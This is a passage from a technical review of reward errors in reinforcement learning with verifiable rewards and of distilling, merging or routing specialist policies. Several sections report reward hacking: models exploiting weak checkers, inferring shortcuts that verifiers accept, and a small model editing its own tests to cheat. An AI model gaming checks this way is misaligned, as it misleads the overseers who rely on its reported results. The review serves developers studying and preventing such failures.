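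If benchmark problems have leaked into a model's training data, a useless reward can appear to restore the model's lost capability. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, describes an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

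They concluded that random rewards mostly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because another study found similar gains in other model families. Either way, a developer who claims that a capability reward restored a skill should repeat a short version of the training with random rewards. Any gain that also appears in that run did not come from the reward's information about correctness.

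### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

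In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix with another function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. For example, a problem from the SymPy mathematics library describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

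Such flaws lower the score when the benchmark is used for testing, but they change what the model learns when it is used as a reward. Suppose the model writes eight correct fixes for the first problem and only one happens to use the hidden name. GRPO gives that fix a score of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each, so training makes seven correct solutions less likely. It reinforces guessing or remembering the original programmer's choices. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 rely on memory in a Django problem, where it recalled from the release notes a parameter that the tests needed and the description did not mention. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix for some problems.

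OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). If about 30% are broken, which is the overall estimate, the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks to reach their 80.3% pass rate.

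Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1% in their review. A reward based on such tests is the same for a partial fix as for a complete one, and a partial fix is easier to write.

### Passing the check without the skill

An accurate check can still miss part of a skill. FActScore splits a long answer into claims, looks each one up, and gives the share that the sources support. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.8, while one with two claims, both true, scores 1. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with this score and with several alternatives. In the table, precision is the share of claims that are true, and recall measures how many of the relevant facts the answer includes.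 The last column gives the win rate on Factory, another set of factual prompts, apparently against the untrained model.

| Factuality reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Factory win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore | 0.532 | 0.473 | 35.9 |
| Truthfulness of claims only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 15.3 |
| Recall, precision and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 65.5 |

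With the truthfulness reward alone, the model made far fewer mistakes on LongWiki but left out almost half of what it used to include. The combined reward fixed this by also scoring coverage. The researchers sampled eight answers per question from the raw model, kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported, and rewarded the new model for including them.

The paper's claim that FActScore rewards consistently sacrifice recall is too strong. Under the FActScore reward, recall rose slightly on two benchmarks, from 0.614 to 0.634 on LongFact and from 0.239 to 0.253 on Factory. A developer who tested only on those two would have missed the recall problem.

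A reward for coverage alone fails in the opposite direction. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task for which they could compute the true score exactly. The model had to say which features of a request made an access-control program allow or block it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a flawed check that rewarded it for naming enough features to settle the decision but never penalised extra ones. After 150 steps the model scored 0.940 on the check, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when only three decided the outcome. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871.

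### Abilities outside the reward

Even an exact reward protects only the skill it measures. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.9 on maths after reinforcement learning on maths, compared with 59.7 for the early checkpoint that was best at other skills. But its instruction-following hardly recovered, and the maths scores did not show this.

An unrewarded ability can also keep falling. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.2-3B's ARC-Challenge score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 during training with an uncorrected, error-prone checker. Averages can also hide losses within the rewarded subject. When three models were each rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer, together they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for 0.7%. Average first-attempt accuracy still held level or rose, presumably because the models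 became more reliable on problems they could already solve.

### Are verifiable rewards harder to game?

One reply to all this is that a program is much harder to fool than a learned reward model, so a developer who uses verifiable rewards has little to fear. For maths problems with known answers, the evidence mostly supports it. Gupta and Joshi report a study on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If such errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

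$$J = 1 - \text{wrongly accepted} - \text{wrongly rejected}$$

This gives 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. Random errors mostly slow learning down. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But that model had probably seen some of the test, since Wu and colleagues found it could complete 21.2% of the shortened problems word for word. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped.

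Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A rule-based checker can have this weakness if it tests a proxy for the skill. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which the model should infer a rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". Models trained on verifiable rewards instead listed each train's direction, and the checker accepted the list. When the researchers also checked each answer on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, training no longer produced this shortcut.

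Code falls somewhere in between. On 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Yet models do not always find such gaps. When a model trained on MBPP, the weak tests inflated its training reward by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The worst case is a model that can edit its own tests. When Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could do so, it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

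The reply therefore holds for final answers compared with a trusted key. It is weaker for code tests, and offers little reassurance when the "verifier" is a language model applying a rubric.

### Auditing the verifier as the policy improves

Training logs can't show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. Suppose the verifier accepts exactly the same answers on two tasks, but all of them are correct on one task and some are wrong on the other. The rewards are identical, so the logs are too, and any detection method based on the logs will flag both tasks equally often. Someone therefore has to check whether a sample of accepted answers is correct. In the paper's experiments, using such checks to correct the training reduced accepted errors and increased correct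 answers.

The audit itself can go wrong as the model improves, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found. Suppose that an answer must be both correct and in the right format, and the developer has a separate verifier for format. A tempting way to audit this verifier is to measure how often it scores a fully successful answer above a failed one (its AUC). If *q* is the share of failed answers that have the right format, then

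$$AUC = (1-q)\,A_{\text{format failures}} + q\,A_{\text{other failures}}$$

where each *A* is the same measure against one kind of failure. A perfect format verifier scores 1 on format failures and 0.5 on the others, since it has no way to tell those from successes. Its AUC is therefore 1 − *q*/2. As the model masters the format, *q* rises and the AUC falls towards 0.5, although the verifier hasn't changed.

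On GSM8K, DPO raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51 but stayed above 0.99 on format failures alone.

A developer who retrains the verifier in response may ruin it. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with verifiers that check whether heart-signal software would fit within time and memory limits. They retrained perfect verifiers on the improved model's outputs, labelled by overall success. On the earlier model's outputs, the AUC for detecting violations fell to about 0.9 for small neural networks and 0.52 to 0.57 for decision trees. The retrained verifiers let through 1 to 6 percentage points more violations when used to choose among 16 candidates.

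Labelling the outputs by whether they broke the limits did not always help, because the improved model rarely broke them and the verifier had few violations to learn from. Mixing in failures from the older model restored the AUC to 1.0. The verifiers were small, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a language model as the verifier.

Developers should therefore test each part of a check on the kind of failure it is meant to catch. They should save examples of these failures from early checkpoints, because new ones take more labelling to find later. To collect 50 format failures by labelling random failed answers, an auditor needs about 60 labels when *q* is 0.16 and 1,250 when it is 0.96.

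### Safeguards and a stopping rule

Some faults are easy to find before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier, or sending it many odd or wrong answers to see which ones it accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues made pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often each check preferred the worse one. The check that rewarded padding preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. A check on the allow-or-block decision alone did no better than chance, and in training it gave no learning signal on 137 of 150 steps. The audit predicted which kind of failure would occur but not how much damage it would do.

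The questions used to train a model should come from a different source than those used to report its results, because overlap filters miss paraphrases. The reporting questions should be newer than the model's training data or freshly generated by a program.

The developer should also leave at least one ability out of the reward. If the reward covers maths and code, the developer might hold out translation and reading comprehension. A lower score on either is a useful warning, but steady scores don't show that the model has kept abilities unlike these two.

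People should read a random sample of high-reward answers at several points in training, because the verifier's error rate can change with the policy. If they find no errors in 60 answers, the true error rate could still be 5%. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 answers without an error. They should also read some rejected answers, because most of the SWE-bench faults would show up there. Even careful reviewers disagree, as the two counts for SWE-bench Pro show.

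There is no standard rule for when to stop, but a developer can adapt the two-in-a-row limit from the second-stage checklist. The developer tests every 50 steps and stops training if, in two tests in a row, the rewarded score is above its starting value and a held-out score is below its own by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the run would end if maths had risen from 74 to 79 while reading had fallen from 70 to 66 and then 65. Before changing the reward, the developer should audit high-reward answers from the last checkpoint within the tolerance.

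Tests need to be this frequent because models can find flaws quickly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models began exploiting biases planted in a judge after 68 to 478 steps. In another, some runs collapsed into mostly empty answers within about 170 steps.

The rule will miss an exploit that raises both scores, such as a style that scores well on every test because the same AI judge grades them all. It can also stop a good run if the tolerance is smaller than the noise in the scores. The rule should measure both changes from the start of the stage, because if it compared each test only with the one before, it would never catch a loss of half a point per test.

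## Training specialists separately and distilling them into one model

Training one policy on a reward with several terms means balancing every aim at every update. A developer can postpone that conflict by training a separate policy, called a specialist, for each aim and then distilling all the specialists into one student model. Suppose one specialist trains only on maths problems and another only on human preferences. The preference specialist may get worse at arithmetic, but that does little harm if the student learns arithmetic from the maths specialist.

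The conflict returns when the student has to fit all these skills into one set of weights. The developer can add up the specialists' weight changes, fine-tune the student on the specialists' answers, or have the specialists score the student's own answers token by token. The last method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), has become popular with developers of large models. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-MOPD* that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers this way and Kimi K3 from nine.

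### How the student learns from several teachers

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure used at the Chinese company Xiaomi:

1. Fine-tune the base model on data from every domain. This SFT checkpoint is the starting point for the specialists and for the student.
2. Make one copy of the checkpoint per domain and train each copy by reinforcement learning, with whatever reward suits its domain. These runs can go on in parallel.
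3. Freeze the specialists, which now serve as teachers. Draw a batch of prompts from all the domains and have the student answer them.
4. Send each answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher reads the student's text and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
5. Move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and return to step 3 for new answers.

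A domain label on each prompt selects the teacher. This routing happens only during training, so the finished student answers users without the teachers or a router.

Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \pi(v)\, \log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_d(v)}\right]$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the student's answer in tokens. At each position *t*, the inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. π(*v*) and π_d(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the domain's teacher give *v* after the same preceding text. This sum is the reverse KL divergence, called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. It therefore penalises the student more for using tokens that the teacher would avoid than for neglecting some tokens that the teacher would use.

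A developer can run this as ordinary reinforcement learning in which every token has its own advantage, the number that tells the algorithm whether to make the token more or less likely:

$$A_t = \log \pi_d(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

Suppose the student gives "so" and "but" a 50% chance each, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. If the student writes "so", the advantage is log 0.8 − log 0.5, or +0.47, and training makes "so" more likely there. If it writes "but", the advantage is −0.92. The average of the two is −0.22, the negative of the reverse KL divergence at that position. Ma and colleagues limit the advantage to between −5 and 5, which has an effect only when one model gives a token more than about 150 times the probability the other does.

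Unlike GRPO, MOPD can use one answer per prompt, and it still provides a training signal on problems that the student always gets wrong. It also needs no verifier at this stage. But the student also copies the teacher's faults, including any trick the specialist learned for exploiting its reward.

### The comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They trained specialists in maths, instruction-following and software engineering. To put the domains on one scale, they measured how much of each specialist's gain a method reproduced:

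$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{SFT student}}{\text{specialist} - \text{SFT student}}$$

A score of 0 means no better than the SFT student, and 1 means as good as the specialist. The last column averages this score over the three domains, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent. Like IFEval, IFBench tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
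|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT student | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning on all domains | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' samples | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
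| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
| Plain averaging of the specialists' weights | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 0.328 |

MOPD also had the most even results across domains, reproducing 91 to 95% of the gain in each. Training on one domain after another kept 98% of the gain in instruction-following, which came first, but only 57% of the gain in maths, because maths accuracy fell during the later software stage. SFT on the specialists' samples matched the specialist in instruction-following but reproduced only 65% of the gain in software engineering.

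The lead over joint training is smaller than it looks in the normalised scores. It is 0.15 points in maths, 1.1 in instruction-following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering gap is eight problems out of 500, each attempted once, and accounts for more than 60% of the lead. Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They also found that MOPD learned faster, levelling off after about 25,000 samples in instruction-following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples, so the whole procedure used more data than joint training. The more convincing advantage is organisational, since only the software team has to start again if the software run fails.

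A second round of specialist training and distillation can recover some of the gains the first round missed. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction specialists from the distilled student and then distilled those, which raised the normalised score from 0.937 to 0.986.

Xiaomi also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, with teachers for maths, code, instruction-following, software engineering and tool use.

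| Benchmark | Student before MOPD | Teacher | Student after MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (agents using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The student matched or beat its teachers on five of the seven tests and reproduced 84% and 88% of their gains on the other two. The method clearly works at this size, but Ma and colleagues compared it with the alternatives only on the smaller model, so it is unknown whether it works better than they do on the larger one.

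### Does the student have to write the answers?

SFT on the specialists' samples is much simpler than MOPD, and its score of 0.824 may reflect a weak version of SFT. Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University made this case in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (October 2026). They collected samples from each specialist once, kept only the successful ones, and tuned the learning rate separately for every method. They used two groups of specialists. The mixed group covered maths, instruction-following and database queries, and the agent group covered a simulated household, a web shop and database queries.

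The table gives the share of the specialists' gains that Qwen3-8B reproduced. The last column is the average change, across four models and both groups, in skills that no specialist was trained on.

| Method | Mixed group (%) | Agent group (%) | Change in untrained skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reinforcement learning | 102.3 | 100.3 | −1.1 |
| Merging the specialists' weights | 98.9 | 99.0 | −2.7 |
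| MOPD | 97.9 | 99.3 | −2.5 |
| MOPD on recorded teacher histories | 96.9 | 97.8 | −3.3 |
| SFT on successful samples | 98.2 | 99.0 | −3.6 |
| SFT on the teachers' full token probabilities | 97.3 | 97.6 | −4.0 |

All four distillation methods did about equally well on the trained skills, with differences smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but they needed very different amounts of compute. On the mixed group, MOPD took 383 GPU-hours, 14.8 times as many as SFT's 26. On the agent group, where the student must act in a live environment, MOPD took 416 GPU-hours, 23.1 times as many as SFT's 18. These figures exclude the one-off compute used to generate the specialists' samples.

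Tuning the learning rate and keeping only successful samples made SFT competitive. The learning rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and the best rates for SFT were about five times those for MOPD, so using one rate for both would have handicapped one of them. Filtering the samples raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 points on the mixed group and 7.0 on the agent group, but raised that of the two MOPD variants by at most 1.6. Ma and colleagues list their settings for MOPD and every kind of reinforcement learning they tried, but not for their SFT baseline.

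Xie and colleagues also repeated part of the *Open-MOPD* study with its released data. SFT scored 23.8 at first, 25.1 with a tuned learning rate and 32.1 when they trained only on successful samples. On-policy distillation scored 32.6. They chose the settings for this repeat using the same benchmarks they reported, so both results are somewhat optimistic. Their main study used separate validation questions.

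The last column of the table, which covers untrained skills, is the most relevant to reducing an alignment tax. MOPD lost 1.1 points less than SFT on these skills, which is consistent with the evidence that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. However, the advantage varied between models, and joint reinforcement learning lost the least. Joint training also matched or exceeded the specialists on Qwen3-8B, which weakens the argument for training specialists, at least when there are few domains and their rewards work well together.

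### Adding up the specialists' weight changes

Merging specialists differs from averaging a model's weights from before and after preference training, because it is meant to combine new skills instead of undoing damage. Plain averaging does this badly. Task arithmetic computes how far each specialist's weights θ_d moved from the shared SFT checkpoint and adds the changes together:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

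Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the SFT checkpoint, 0.26 in the maths specialist, 0.20 in the instruction specialist and 0.17 in the software specialist. The changes from the checkpoint are +0.06, 0 and −0.03. Averaging the three specialists is the same as setting every coefficient *c* to one third, and gives a merged weight of 0.21. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives 0.23.

Averaging therefore keeps only a third of each specialist's change. It reproduced 33% of the specialists' gains both in Ma and colleagues' comparison and in the *Open-MOPD* experiments, which used a model a tenth of the size. The match may be partly luck, but trying only plain averaging isn't a fair test of merging.

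Larger coefficients transfer more of each skill but also more of the interference between skills. Xie and colleagues found that merging worked better in larger models, reproducing 99.0% of the specialists' gains in Qwen3-8B and 87.3% in Qwen3-1.7B. Across four models, it reproduced 96.6% of the gains for the mixed group and 87.9% for the agent group, whose skills overlap more. Computing the merged weights takes minutes on a CPU, but choosing the coefficients still requires testing on GPUs.

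### When the teacher doesn't suit the student

Specialists trained from the student's own checkpoint still produce text much like the student's. Ma and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a separately trained model that is much larger and stronger at maths. Its reverse KL divergence from the student started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist.

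The student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas it had reached 65.3% with its own specialist. With a variant of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed around step 18 and the final score was 0.4%. This variant had worked nearly as well as the usual one with the original specialist, at 0.909 against 0.937. The large model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so most of the advantages were negative. Negative advantages show the student what to avoid but give it little information about what to write instead.

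A larger teacher can still help if the developer trains on its answers. Xie and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B from specialists with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Gain reproduced, mixed group (%) | Gain reproduced, agent group (%) | Untrained skills, mixed group (points) | Untrained skills, agent group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful samples | 92.5 | 99.3 | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| MOPD | 77.4 | 73.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 |

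SFT taught the student more of the new skills than MOPD did, but it did four times as much damage to its other skills. If the student will become a general assistant, the MOPD result may well be better, and a comparison limited to the trained skills would not have shown this.

Teachers that are weaker than the student cause a different problem. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, argue that a student trained to match a weaker teacher can't go beyond it. They keep a verifiable reward as the objective and use the teacher only to speed up learning. Their method finds the direction *d* in which the teacher's own token scores moved during its reinforcement learning, and strengthens the part of the student's update *g* that lies along that direction:

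$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\, d$$

If *d* = (1, 0), *g* = (0.3, 0.4) and λ = 1, the update becomes (0.6, 0.4). If *g* is (−0.3, 0.4) instead, the update becomes (−0.6, 0.4), so the verifier determines which way the student moves even when the teacher moved the other way. The method phases in this second case gradually because the student's own answers are less reliable early on. Park and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter student matched its four 4-billion-parameter teachers with 55% fewer updates than joint training, and eventually outperformed all four. The method needs a verifier in every domain, so it suits mathematics better than human preferences.

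### When one teacher drowns out another

Even with well-matched teachers, the student may learn much less from one than from the rest. Gao and colleagues found this when they distilled specialists in maths, code and instruction-following into SmolLM3-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. Their plain version of MOPD reproduced only 35.6% of the specialists' gains, compared with 49.3% for joint training and 71.7% for task arithmetic.

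They first suspected that the teachers contradicted one another. To check, they had all three score the same tokens. The highest and lowest log probabilities differed by 0.126 on average, and by more than 1 on only 0.62% of tokens. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement made the student slightly worse.

The main problem was that maths and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, while instruction-following answers averaged 409. The loss was averaged over all the tokens in a batch, so instruction-following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the training signal. Ma and colleagues' formula divides each answer's loss by its length before averaging, which gives short and long answers equal weight. That difference may explain part of the gap between the two results, although the models and data also differed.

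*Open-MOPD* corrects the imbalance in three ways. First, it weights each domain's tokens by the domain's target share divided by its actual share. For a target of one third, that multiplies the instruction-following tokens by about 34 and the maths tokens by 0.67. Second, it gives more weight to domains where the student is still far from its teacher, measured by the average size of the per-token signal. When Gao and colleagues instead gave more weight to domains with a small gap, training collapsed at step 74. Third, when the student makes several updates on the same batch of answers, the method reuses the teacher's probabilities but recomputes the student's, because they change after each update.

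| Version | Updates per batch | Average score | Share of the specialists' gains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT student | – | 25.67 | 0 |
| Plain MOPD | 1 | 28.05 | 35.6 |
| With token weights | 1 | 29.22 | 53.1 |
| With token and gap weights | 1 | 29.94 | 63.9 |
| Plain MOPD | 4 | 29.28 | 54.0 |
| With token and gap weights | 4 | 30.43 | 71.3 |
| All three corrections | 4 | 31.24 | 83.4 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 35.6% to 83.4%, but part of this comes from making four updates per batch instead of one and using batches four times as large. Those changes alone raised plain MOPD to 54%, so the corrections account for about 29 of the 48 percentage points.

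Later work raises doubts about the rest. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same released specialists and found hardly any difference between plain MOPD, at 31.36, and *Open-MOPD*, at 31.39. Merging the specialists by task arithmetic, with every coefficient set to 1, scored 31.48 without any distillation. Both studies average scores over the same six benchmarks, but they use different settings to generate answers.

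Yang and colleagues object that a student can differ from its teacher without being worse. For example, it may write a correct proof in different words, and copying the teacher's wording would gain nothing. Their method, CA-MOPD, starts from the merged specialists and weights each domain by the teacher's remaining advantage in verified accuracy. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student started at 50% and has reached 58%, a fifth of the original gap remains, so the domain's weighting factor falls to 0.2. The factor never drops below 0.05, and it rises to at least 1 if the student falls more than 2 points below its best score. Raising the factor in this way would also be useful for an alignment domain that declines while the student learns something else.

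CA-MOPD scored 32.22, 0.83 points above *Open-MOPD*. Two thirds of that lead comes from IFBench, where the scores are consistent with a difference of ten prompts out of 300. Maths rose 1.5 points from the merged starting point and instruction-following rose 1.8, but code fell 1.1 even though it received the largest share of the training signal. Because these differences are so small, merging is arguably the best method to try first on a model of this size.

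### Specialists for safety and human preference

None of the comparisons so far had a safety or preference specialist. Instruction-following comes closest, but it only covers instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a product whose experts cover software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge, but not safety or preferences. These results therefore show that one student can learn several capabilities, but not that alignment can be added without a loss in performance.

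Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, is a more relevant case. It has 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists in three families:

- Reasoning: maths, science and engineering, and code.
- Agents and tools: coding, general tool use, work in one workspace, work across several, and search.
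- Preference and alignment: instruction-following, human preference, safety, and abstention, meaning when to decline to answer.

Upstage trained twelve specialists, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and distilled them into one model with MOPD. It trained the student only to match the relevant teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, with no reward for correct answers. Upstage accepted that this made the student less likely to surpass its teachers.

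This design could in principle keep the alignment tax low, but the evaluation doesn't measure it. The evaluation compares the finished model with its predecessor and with rivals on knowledge, reasoning, agent and Korean-language benchmarks. It gives no scores for the specialists or for the student before distillation, and none of its benchmarks tests refusals. The nearest evidence is a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, in which judges preferred Solar Open 2 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 26.6%. The widest margins were in alignment, honesty and safety. This is encouraging about the finished model's behaviour, but a comparison with another company's model can't show how much capability Solar Open 2 lost by being trained to behave that way.

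Upstage, or anyone with a similar set of specialists, could measure the alignment tax by repeating only the final distillation. One student would learn from all twelve teachers and another from nine, leaving out the human preference, safety and abstention teachers. Both would get the same number of prompts from each of the nine shared teachers. The difference between the students in maths and coding would be the alignment tax of the three omitted teachers. Testing the safety specialist and the student with twelve teachers on harmful requests, and on harmless requests that resemble them, would show how much alignment was lost in distilling the specialists into one model.

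Safety specialists may also be harder to combine than the ones in the published experiments. Refusals are short, so a loss averaged over tokens would give them almost no weight. The teachers' predictions may conflict more, too. Gao and colleagues found little conflict between maths, code and instruction-following, but a safety teacher and a chemistry teacher could assign very different probabilities to the first words of the same answer.

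Each prompt in Solar Open 2's training had exactly one teacher, so a person or a rule had to choose which specialist would score the student's answer. If a user asks for friendly advice on a loan, and the developer has labelled such prompts as human preference, the preference specialist will also score the arithmetic. Any alignment tax from that specialist's own training can then reach the student. Sending these prompts to the maths specialist would protect the calculation but might make the advice less considerate.

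### Costs in teachers, memory and data

Training the specialists usually takes more resources than any other step. Ma and colleagues trained their three specialists on about 500,000 answers in total before starting distillation. Merging, SFT on samples and MOPD all need the same specialists, so the choice of method affects only the later steps.

In MOPD, generating the student's answers takes most of the remaining time, and it took 86.5 to 96% of each training step in Xie and colleagues' runs. Scoring is faster because a teacher can process a finished answer in one pass. Ma and colleagues ran the teachers as separate services that scored early answers while the student was still generating later ones. The scoring added almost no time, but it needs extra GPUs. CA-MOPD's accuracy checks took another 3% of each step.

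Memory becomes a problem when the teachers are large. At the usual 16-bit precision, twelve models with 250 billion parameters each take up about 6 terabytes in total. Upstage kept copies of all twelve in ordinary memory and loaded one at a time onto the GPUs, grouping answers by teacher so that it swapped less often. The vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so a full set of a teacher's probabilities for one small batch takes about 26 gigabytes. Upstage sent the teacher's internal state instead, which is 48 times smaller, and recomputed the probabilities from it in pieces. Smaller projects don't have these memory problems, and Gao and colleagues ran their whole recipe on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs.

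The data for MOPD's last stage is easy to collect because it consists only of prompts with domain labels, without reference answers. The earlier stages need much more data. Gao and colleagues' shared SFT stage used about 94,000 examples for maths, 50,000 for code and 820,000 for instruction-following, and each specialist then needed its own prompts and reward. A preference specialist needs human comparisons or a reward model trained on them.

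Adding a specialist later requires another round of distillation, and the developer has to decide whether to include the old domains again. Ma and colleagues left software engineering out of their second round, and its score fell from 50.4% to 50.2%, a difference of one problem out of 500. Safety may not hold up as well without its teacher, so a developer who leaves it out should repeat the safety tests after the round.

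## Routing each prompt to a specialised policy

Distillation puts all the specialists' skills into one set of weights, where they can interfere with one another. A developer can instead keep the policies separate and add a router that chooses one for each prompt. A capability policy that never went through the damaging alignment stage can answer ordinary prompts, while an aligned policy answers the sensitive ones. Users' prompts don't come with the domain labels that select a teacher during distillation, so the router has to infer the right policy from the prompt itself. The remaining alignment tax depends on how often it chooses the wrong one.

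### What to route, and when

The policies can be whole models, which are easy to build and update separately, but each takes up memory. Low-rank adapters need much less memory because the policies can share one base model. The policies can also be experts inside a single network. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks (the experts), and a built-in router picks a few of them for each token.

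A router that picks one policy per prompt is easy to test, because that policy writes the whole answer. Routing each token separately allows the policy to change partway through, which suits prompts with mixed needs but makes the routing decisions much harder to inspect.

The router can make a hard choice, using only one policy, or it can take a weighted mix of the policies' outputs. If the capability policy's output at some point in the network is 2.0 and the aligned policy's is −1.0, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.1. Mixing reduces the effect of mistakes when the router is uncertain, but it produces behaviour that neither policy showed when tested alone. The continual-learning survey by Chen and colleagues describes a similar trade-off. Isolating skills in separate modules protects them but sometimes weakens transfer between them, while combining modules helps transfer but requires more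 control over interference.

### What the router's mistakes cost

Suppose the capability policy scores 80 on ordinary prompts and the aligned policy scores 72. On sensitive prompts, they answer unsafely 60% and 2% of the time. If the router sends a share *a* of ordinary prompts and a share *b* of sensitive prompts to the wrong policy, then

$$\text{score} = 80 - 8a, \qquad \text{unsafe rate} = 2\% + 58\% \times b$$

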